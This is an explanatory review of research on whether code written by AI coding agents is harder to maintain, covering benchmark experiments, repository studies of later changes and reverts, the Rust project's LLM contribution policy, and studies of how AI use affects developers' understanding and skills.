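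The two starting points pass the same tests and the second task is identical, so any consistent difference in success should come from who wrote the earlier code.

Patel and colleagues began with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Multilingual consist of bug fixes, FeatBench consists of new features, and SWE-Bench Pro mixes fixes, features and refactoring. The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all from 2025 or early 2026. Different models got through step 3 on different tasks, so the main comparison uses the 406 tasks on which all four did.

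Each cell below shows the percentage of issues resolved on human-written code, then on agent-written code, with the change in percentage points in brackets. The last column combines the four benchmarks, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | FeatBench | All 406 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71.7 → 66.7 (−5.1) | 53.1 → 50.0 (−3.1) | 46.3 → 38.6 (−7.7) | 50.0 → 56.2 (+6.2) | 53.2 → 47.0 (−6.2) |
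| GPT-5 | 62.6 → 61.6 (−1.0) | 46.9 → 50.0 (+3.1) | 39.0 → 39.8 (+0.8) | 56.2 → 43.8 (−12.5) | 46.1 → 46.1 (0.0) |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.7 → 62.6 (−3.0) | 62.5 → 59.4 (−3.1) | 45.2 → 32.0 (−13.1) | 62.5 → 56.2 (−6.2) | 52.2 → 42.6 (−9.6) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7 → 68.7 (−6.1) | 65.6 → 62.5 (−3.1) | 43.6 → 36.7 (−6.9) | 56.2 → 56.2 (0.0) | 53.4 → 47.3 (−6.2) |

Three of the four models did worse overall on agent code. The fourth, GPT-5, resolved 187 of the 406 issues in both conditions. The FeatBench column is weak evidence because it covers only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points is one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two. GLM's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro is much better supported, at 34 of about 259 tasks. Averaged across the models, performance fell most on refactoring (8.2 points) and least on bug fixes (4.1 points).

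*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, appears to describe an earlier version of the same experiment. It reports that agent code "consistently" led to more failures, with falls of 1 to 13 points, but the fuller results are less uniform.

Patel and colleagues ran each model once per task and starting point. Agents don't behave identically from one run to the next, so some results would have differed even if both starting points had been the same. Outcomes differed in 454 of the roughly 2,500 pairs of runs in the full data. In 64.3% of those 454 pairs, the agent succeeded when starting from human code and failed when starting from agent code, and in 35.7% the reverse happened. Chance alone would have produced something close to an even split, so it does seem to matter whether a human or an agent wrote the code.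 However, the result was the same in more than four-fifths of all pairs.

### Why agents did worse on agent code

To look for causes, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the cases where the outcomes differed. If p is the probability that the human code is the one that led to success, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the case, such as how much more complex the agent's code was than the human code. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference, and a higher one means that it favours the human code.

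The static metrics of the inherited code, including cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume, had odds ratios between 0.92 and 1.03, none distinguishable from 1. Changes to input validation or error handling had an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). If the probability in favour of the human code were 60% without such a change, it would be about 73% with one.

Suppose the human developers' function stops with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Both pass the existing tests because none of them leaves the setting out. If someone then adds a feature that relies on the error, it will work with the developers' function but fail with the agent's. This is what Green and Blackwell call a hidden dependency, and it wouldn't show up in a complexity score.

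The human code also tended to do better on easier tasks, and when the second edit took more lines on the agent's version than on the human version (an odds ratio of 1.88 per unit on the researchers' scale). Those extra lines may result from difficulty with the edit as much as cause it. All the features together explained only a small part of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.069).

The researchers then asked a language model to trace individual failures. It examined 262 cases in which the human code had done better and the agent's code behaved differently or went beyond the requested functions. The difference was still there, unchanged, after the second edit in 86% of these cases, but it led directly to the failed test in only 54 (20.6%), so most of the failures remain unexplained. The labels look fairly reliable, since a human check of 50 confirmed the distinction used in the regression for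 48 of them.

Some of the gap may also come from the experiment's use of existing public projects. The developers wrote the tests for each issue with their own code in mind, so a test might require the specific kind of error their code raises. A model may have seen the human code during training. Either effect would favour the human version without making it easier for a stranger to edit.

Other features of the experiment's design probably make the gap smaller than it would be in practice. The agents filled in functions that people had already planned, using descriptions that listed the steps and edge cases, so they had no chance to choose a bad overall structure.

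Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage for agents' own code once it passed all its earlier tests. That is hard to reconcile with the CodeThread results, because the agent code there always passed the tests of existing behaviour. Pan and colleagues used much smaller projects, and the results might differ because large projects have more unwritten conventions for an agent to break, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

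### When agents keep changing the same code

Problems have little time to build up over a single follow-on edit. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them in three to eight steps. In one of the 36 problems, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes and then another three languages. An agent that designs its first version only for Python will have a lot to undo. The agents decide the internal structure of their programs themselves, and they can't see the tests or their conversations from earlier steps.

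No agent passed every test at every step of any problem. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 steps. This measure is strict, because one early mistake can make every later step fail and the agents had to guess some of the edge cases. When only the tests for the current step were counted, GPT-5.5's score was 28.1%. Across all the models, the pass rate for core functions fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a step more than doubled, even though the agents changed a smaller share of the code.

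These trends could arise because the code was getting harder to edit, because the later steps were harder, or because the growing programs took longer to read. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no agent attempted the later steps on code that people had written.

Orlanski and colleagues do compare the structure of the agents' code with 473 human-led Python projects. They measure erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

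mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and nine functions of 25 lines with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160 and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so erosion is 160 / (160 + 180), or 47%.

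Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in the human projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The model wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the repeated logic into a separate function. Established projects are not an ideal comparison for programs only a few steps old, but even the hobby projects in the sample averaged 33%.

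It is less clear that this untidiness hurt the agents. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote tidier code under the same instructions and passed as many steps as before. The instructions may have distracted the models from the task, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tidier code. Still, like CodeThread, it provides no evidence that better scores on structural metrics help an agent with its next edit.

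*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with human-written code instead. In each of its 100 tasks, agents try to bring a real Python project to the state its developers reached an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) later. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

Progress is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed. If a project starts with 80 passing tests and the target is 100, reaching 95 scores 0.75. Dropping to 60 scores −0.25, because the agents have broken a quarter of what used to work. The final score is a weighted average over the rounds,

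score = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

where aᵢ is the progress after round i. Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, which rewards agents whose early changes don't get in the way later. A skilled agent could also score well by coping with its own mess, so the score reflects the agent's ability as much as the editability of the code.

Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. The experiment's rules stopped the agents from running the tests themselves, which would make such breakages more common than in ordinary use. On the tasks they completed, all 20 models tended to score worse than the human developers on the maintainability index, though 15 scored better on a tool that checks naming and layout.

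MaintainCoder, an earlier project that Patel and colleagues describe, changes the requirements of competition programming problems in invented ways and tests whether the modified code works. These problems are very different from the large, shared projects where most maintenance happens.

Newer models do better on some of these measures. Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always outscored its older ones. In the structural results from Orlanski and colleagues, erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. Later models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are already dated. The Opus figures suggest that more capable models may not write tidier code unless they are trained or told to.

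### Does an agent's difficulty predict a person's?

None of these experiments had people edit code that an agent had written on its own. Borg and colleagues had people edit the code, but people had also guided the AI that helped write it. Patel and colleagues used code written by unsupervised agents, but other agents edited it. They considered adding human editors but decided that it would take too many developers. So when the two studies disagree, the cause could be who wrote the code, who edited it, or both.

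The results with agents seem most likely to apply to people when the inherited code does something unexpected. For example, a function that silently replaces a missing setting can mislead anyone who doesn't read it closely. People who know the project well might be misled even more easily, because they would expect the function to follow the project's conventions.

Predictions based on size and repetition are much less reliable. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and update all seven near-identical pairs of branches, while a person may get bored and miss one. But a developer who remembers why a strange check exists, or can ask the colleague who added it, may avoid a mistake that an agent would make.

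The experiments also measured different things. Patel and colleagues recorded whether the agent succeeded, while Borg and colleagues timed people who all eventually succeeded. Someone who runs into an unexpected default value may lose an afternoon and still finish the job. An agent's success rate can't predict that delay, even if the same line of code causes the agent to fail.

A fairly small study could test whether the edits that agents fail at are also hard for people. Patel and colleagues suggest trying human editors on a selected subset of their tasks, and the 54 failures traced to a change in behaviour would be a good start. Developers could attempt the same edits on both versions, along with some tasks on which the agents had succeeded both times. If people slowed down or failed mainly on the 54, cheap trials with agents could help identify problems early for human maintainers.

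## Who maintains AI-written code in real projects?

People do most of the maintenance on AI-written code. In the public projects researchers have followed, agents made roughly one in eight to one in six of the later changes to code that agents had written. It is much less clear whether this code needs more upkeep than human-written code, because repository histories lack random assignment and the same code can seem to last longer or shorter depending on how researchers count.

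### Files that agents created

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,016 files in 100 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. AI coding agents (Copilot, Claude Code, Devin or Cursor) had created half of the files, and people had created the other half in the same projects over the same period. The researchers collected every later commit to these files through January 2026, which gave each file at least six months of history.

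| | 508 AI-written files | 508 human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Commits by people | 83.2% | 93.0% |
| Commits by agents | 16.8% | 7.0% |
| Commits that added features | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| Commits that fixed bugs | 11.7% | 16.8% |

In the first month, AI-written files received about half as many commits as human-written ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole period AI-written files received 3.0 commits per file, compared with 3.3 for human-written files. Commits also tended to change a smaller share of an AI-written file than of a human-written one.

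Sawada and colleagues offer three explanations: the AI-written code may be stable, developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand, or some files may be unused, so nobody runs into their faults. Avoidance seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the AI-written files received more feature additions than the human-written files (336 against 256). However, those additions could be concentrated in a few files while developers left many others alone. The smaller number of bug fixes is consistent with either stable or unused code, since both produce few bug reports. Developers may also have kept agents away from the most important files, and the researchers did not control for this possibility.

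The 17% figure for agents is based on the account name on each commit. If a developer asks an assistant for a change and commits it under their own name, it counts as human work. People were therefore responsible for most of the maintenance, but they did an unknown share of it through AI rather than by editing the code themselves.

### How the same code can last longer or shorter

GitClear, which sells code-analysis tools, gave the earliest warnings. It measured churn across millions of changed lines, and its reports, described by Rahman and colleagues, suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. These were early figures from a vendor, and total churn can rise for many reasons while AI use is spreading.

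Later researchers followed code from individual pull requests and still disagreed. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement measurement methods could explain. They reanalysed 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests added to 215 projects. They compared human code with code from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and with code from four agents that developers supervise to varying degrees (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

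Their main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the two kinds of code change:

hazard ratio = rate of change of unmodified agent lines / rate of change of unmodified human lines

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 human lines that are still in their original form change on a given day. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 of every 1,000 such agent lines change that day, so the agent's code lasts longer. A ratio above 1 means that it changes sooner. For Devin's code, the ratio moved from one side of 1 to the other with each of four choices:

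| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Follow each line by its number: 0.99 | Follow each line through moves and renames: 1.29 |
| Weighting | Count every line once: 0.90 | Count every block of added lines once: 1.56 |
| Time window | Include code with at least 5 months of history: 0.90 | Include code with at least 8 months: 1.70 |
| Comparison group | Human code from all projects: 0.90 | Human code from the same project: 1.06 |

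Trackers that rely on line numbers record many changes that never happened. If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, line 40 becomes line 41, and the tracker finds different text at line 40. After checking about 300 lines by hand, the researchers estimated that only 36% of the changes these trackers recorded were real, compared with 99% for a tracker that follows lines when they move. The false changes affected human code more than Devin's, which made Devin's code look better by comparison.

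The weighting matters because one pull request, to a project called pdfme, supplied 42% of all Devin's lines. Only 4.8% of those lines changed, which greatly lowers Devin's overall rate when every line counts equally. In Devin's five largest pull requests, 5.5% of the lines changed, compared with 37.5% in the other 407.

That pull request also explains much of the effect of the time window. Devin's pdfme code was too recent to have eight months of history, so the longer window excluded it, along with 141 other pull requests. When the researchers excluded the same 142 pull requests but tracked the rest for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with the eight-month window. The change therefore came from which code they included, not from the longer tracking period.

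Projects differ in how quickly they rewrite all their code, so the choice of comparison group affects the result. Only 31 of the 215 projects contained Devin's code, and they typically had more contributors than the rest. Individual projects can also show opposite results. In wandb/weave, 17% of the 332 lines from supervised agents later changed, against 93% of the 296 human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, 73% of the 30 agent lines changed, against 1.3% of the 1,068 human lines. With samples this small, a single commit could produce most of the difference.

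The results are also statistically uncertain, because one commit often changes many lines in the same project. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, it did so in only 3, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. Within projects, they could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more, so they could have missed a smaller difference in either direction between how long Devin's code and human code last.

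The results for supervised agents were more consistent. Their code seemed to last longer than human code in 42 of 44 analyses, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same projects.

People did most of the later work on agents' code under every way of counting. They made 87.7% of the commits that modified it, or 83.7% if commits that credit an agent as co-author count as the agent's. Some of the agents' share was hardly maintenance. Devin typically changed its own code within three days of the merge, and in 14 of 20 cases the researchers examined, it was continuing the original task or moving on to the next in a series.

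Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that agents' code needed more or fewer bug fixes. After they corrected for classification errors, about 24% of the commits that modified each kind of code were fixes. This makes Sawada's finding of a lower share of bug fixes in AI-written files seem less reliable, because it also came from an automatic classifier, with a precision of 78%.

### Complexity and duplication in a larger sample

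Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" that credit an AI tool, and found 19,816. They matched the AI-written functions and files with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI.

The AI-written and human-written files had similar structures. Many of the differences in complexity were statistically significant, as even tiny differences tend to be in a sample this large, but the effects were small. The AI-written files contained more comments and a smaller share of duplicated lines (14.3%, compared with 27.6% in the human-written files).

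Almost all of that gap came from copying between files, which leaves an editor with ten fee tables to update. Within a single file, the two groups had similar amounts of duplication. The copied addition functions that Zhu and colleagues saw were within a single file, so the two findings are compatible. However, Mao and colleagues used a tool that looks for repeated text, and such tools can miss two functions that do the same job but are written differently. If an agent writes a second date parser because it didn't find the first, the figures may not include that duplicate.

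AI-involved code received more follow-up work than human code. There was little difference after seven days, but within 30 and 90 days the AI-involved code had received more changes from more people, mostly in a small subset of cases. It also took longer for a second developer to change it, 28 days against 11. The comparison may be biased against AI, because the human code came from deliberately chosen stable periods in each project's history, while the AI code did not have to.

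Sawada and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer changes to AI-written files. Neither their sample nor Mao's represents AI-written code in general. Sawada's consisted of whole files that agents had committed in 2025. Most of Mao's was code that people had credited to ChatGPT in a comment, and developers who leave such comments may be unusual.

### Twice the pull requests and no more reverts

Most of this evidence comes from open-source projects, but one software company let researchers examine its private development history. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April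 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI increased their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise affected everyone at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant.

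The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. Elsewhere, revert rates seem to depend on the agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted commits by OpenHands, another coding agent, 34% more often.

A steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it misses a lot:

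- **Volume.** If a team goes from 100 pull requests a month to 200 and reverts 2% of them, it has four failures to deal with instead of two. At this company, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times.
- **Repairs.** Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.
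- **Editability.** Nobody reverts a change because it will be awkward to edit next year. By then, reverting it might be impractical because other code depends on it.

Reviewers had less time to catch such problems before the merge, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

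Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by more than half for both kinds of pull request. Fewer people may therefore know the code well enough to change it later.

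### Contribution rules and the Rust project's policy

Open-source projects also have to deal with code sent by strangers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most closed without an explicit review, and few projects had guidelines for agents.

In August 2026, the Rust project, which develops the Rust programming language, announced detailed rules on large language models (LLMs). Five of its teams adopted them for its main repository, which contains the compiler. Jynn Nelson, who wrote the original version, explains the reasons in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026): a polished pull request used to show that the contributor had put in effort, understood the code and might stay to help, but with LLMs it no longer does.

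Review was already a bottleneck, with 1,281 pull requests open at the time. Some contributors also pasted reviewers' questions into a language model and pasted its answers back. Nelson says reviewers care less about the code than about whether its author understands it and has planned how it will change.

The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets people use language models privately to ask questions, explore code and check their own work. They may also submit trivial changes, such as typo fixes, if they disclose the use of a model. Any other code that a model originally wrote has to meet stricter conditions, even if a person has since edited it:

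| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosed | The author says that they used a language model, and the pull request carries an "ai-assisted" label. |
| Pre-arranged | A reviewer agrees to review the AI-written change before the author opens the pull request. |
| Non-critical | The change is extremely unlikely to damage soundness, the guarantee that safe Rust code cannot corrupt memory. |
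| High-quality | The code meets at least the same standard as other changes. |
| Well-tested | Tests cover every edge case that the author or reviewer can think of. If that part of the code has no test suite, the author must write one or close the pull request. |
| Well-reviewed | The author and the reviewer both commit to fully understanding the code. |

Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from the "non-critical" condition, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. Under the policy, an AI review can never replace a human one.

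The Rust project has several rules that protect people's ability to edit its code directly. Contributors may not use a model to write documentation, substantial code comments or the compiler's error messages. Programmers usually use comments to record the reasons that the code itself leaves out, so under this rule a person has to know those reasons. The project's guide for contributors, *Writing LLM-created code*, also tells them to keep changes small enough for the author and reviewer to understand every part. The project's policy bans any process that only a language model can carry out, and requires teams to write documentation primarily for people.

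The project also limits the volume of AI-written changes. If they make up more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below 50%. The limit is meant to keep AI from overwhelming the codebase or becoming a practical requirement for contributors. The company that He and colleagues studied would have far exceeded it.

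The rules rely heavily on honesty. The policy says that many of them are unenforceable and that their purpose is to make people choose between following them and knowingly breaking them. Lying about AI use leads to a warning, and repeated lies may lead to a ban. In the project's discussion thread on the policy, one commenter asked whether it would ban speech-to-text software that uses a language model to correct misheard words, which would shut out some disabled contributors. The commenter also asked about autocomplete tools. The policy treats these like any other use of a model, though it says most of their suggestions will probably be trivial.

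The Rust teams describe the rules for AI-written code as an experiment. They plan to track whether contributors who use AI do useful work, learn from it and come back. Those measures are a better guide to who will be able to maintain the compiler than a count of merged pull requests. The project has not yet published any results.

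## Do people keep the knowledge they need to make changes?

People often never gain the knowledge they need to change what AI wrote. In several short experiments, people who used AI to write code understood or remembered less afterwards than people who did more of the work themselves. Researchers have rarely tested whether this stops them from changing the code later, so that is much less certain.

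### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Storey illustrates cognitive debt with a student team in her entrepreneurship course, where teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

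Storey at first attributed the trouble to cognitive debt alone. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she adds that the students had also failed to write down their reasons, and she now separates three problems. *Technical debt* consists of shortcuts and poor structure in the code that make a system harder to change. *Cognitive debt* occurs when people lose their shared understanding of the system or never form one. *Intent debt* occurs when documents, tests and other records fail to state the system's goals, constraints and reasons.

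The delivery-fee program can have all three kinds of debt. Ten copies of the fee table are technical debt. If nobody at the shop remembers why the surcharge was added, that is cognitive debt. If nobody wrote the reason down either, that is intent debt, and a new programmer might not be able to work it out from the code.

Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because it can refactor code and write tests, but she expects the other two kinds to build up faster. She reasons that even someone writing messy code has to work out what it should do, while someone who accepts an AI's code can skip that effort.

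The student team is only an anecdote. Storey acknowledges that the code might also have been messy, and she doesn't report how much of it AI had written. The warning signs she lists, such as changes with surprising results and newcomers who stay confused despite the documentation, are also common in old systems that people wrote by hand. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines the debt in a way that would be easier to test, as the gap between what a person or team understands and what they need to understand for current or future work. Under this definition, the size of the debt depends on the change. For example, a programmer may know enough to raise the remote surcharge but not enough to replace the pricing scheme.

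### Learning a new library with AI

The best-known experiment comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging, without using AI.

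According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27 (d = 0.74, p = 0.010), which is about 15%, although the paper reports it as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster (about 23 minutes against 25), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

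The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Mean time | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
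| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The scores suggest that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups were tiny and nobody was assigned to them. Developers who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library without requiring anyone to change a program. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than chat assistants do, because an agent's user has even less to work out.

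### Understanding and extending an agent's code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people's knowledge of their own code and then had them change it. They asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. At random, some students got an agent that edited their files, and the others got a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples of syntax. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All of them then answered 12 questions about the code they had submitted, seeing only the snippets that a question showed them:

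| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in your code? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The questions in the bottom row test the knowledge closest to what an editor needs, and the two groups scored almost the same on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest these questions may have been too easy.

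The students then had 20 minutes for a surprise task, which was to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own game. This time everyone had only the syntax chatbot. After adjusting for background ability, the former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The experiment therefore found no clear difference in the ability to make the next change.

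Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out. The agent gave its users a more complete game to build on, which added about 18 points, but their weaker understanding took away about 20. The first effect is plausible. The evidence for the second is a correlation, and students who understood their code better may have been better at extending it for other reasons. The game was also small. The agent users' main file averaged 125 lines, which a student can reread in a few minutes, so they could easily make up for what they didn't know. People maintaining a large system can't reread all of it before each change.

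### Does the loss last?

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had undergraduates write three short C programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, then tested their recall of the programs. Among the 55 students whose results were analysed, the ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%) but recalled less about them, both immediately (41% against 53%) and after 48 hours (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster.

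Other studies found no loss. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator improved their work during practice and made no significant difference to how correct their answers were in later tests, either straight away or after a week. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies from 2023 to 2025 with 1,069 learners. They measured the difference in exam results in standard deviations:

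- When the exam barred AI, students who had learned with AI scored 0.06 lower (95% interval −0.36 to +0.24).
- When those students could also use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 higher (+0.24 to +1.28).

On average, learning with AI neither improved nor clearly reduced students' ability to work without it. Results varied widely between studies, and the data are consistent with a modest harm.

These results may differ from those of the single-session experiments because the tests covered different kinds of material. Lectures and homework go over the material in a course exam repeatedly, so a student who let AI do one exercise has other chances to learn it. A quiz about a program someone wrote an hour ago covers material they met only once. Software maintainers are mostly in that second position, because no course teaches the unusual design decisions in their employer's code. The single-session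 results therefore seem more relevant to editability than the exam results, though they come from smaller studies.

Long-term evidence is scarce, and the larger studies come from mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice than those without access, but 17% worse in an exam taken without GPT-4. None of these experiments followed experienced developers for months.

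### When practice disappears

Experienced developers start with skills that students lack, so the risk for them is losing those skills through disuse. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic account of this problem. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. Those cases are rare and difficult, and people no longer get the daily practice that would prepare them. In software, an agent might make the easy changes for a year, then fail at a hard one and leave it to a developer who has barely touched the code in that time.

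The usual example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes, and guidelines now recommend that pilots practise manual flying regularly. The crash fits Bainbridge's account, but a lack of training does not show that the pilots had lost a skill they once had.

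Researchers have better measurements for doctors who perform colonoscopies. Some clinics use AI that highlights possible growths during the examination, and researchers can check how many growths the doctors find when it is off. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%. The researchers used existing records, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

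A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from before.

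The timing may partly explain the disagreement. The Polish clinics were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured the decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 174 examinations each after the AI was removed, which would have given them time to recover any skill they had lost. If so, the loss is real but reversible with practice. Software teams might then be able to recover lost skills too, provided that someone still sets aside changes for people to make by hand.

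### Can AI explanations replace what people don't know?

Developers have always inherited code that they didn't write, and the editors in Borg and colleagues' trial changed such code without AI. Storey agrees that cognitive debt is not new and that no single person needs to understand a whole system, but she argues that the gap in understanding now grows faster and is harder to notice. Some practitioners she cites think people often don't need to understand the system at all, just as managers have always had to trust their staff.

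Shared conventions can also partly replace detailed knowledge. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) says that writers on cognitive debt have overlooked how team conventions help people understand a system. For example, if every part of a system validates its inputs in the same way, a developer can find the validation step in a file they have never opened.

The most obvious remedy is to ask an AI to explain the code when someone needs to change it. Many developers believe AI extends what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 36.9% of 331 surveyed developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, described taking on work previously beyond their reach. These are opinions about AI help in general, and tests of understanding have been less encouraging.

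In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. They worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but scored no better on questions about the existing code (p = 0.59). Because they used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little, that familiarity could have hidden a loss of understanding. The students who understood the most went back 4.7 times as often as the others to inspect code they had just written.

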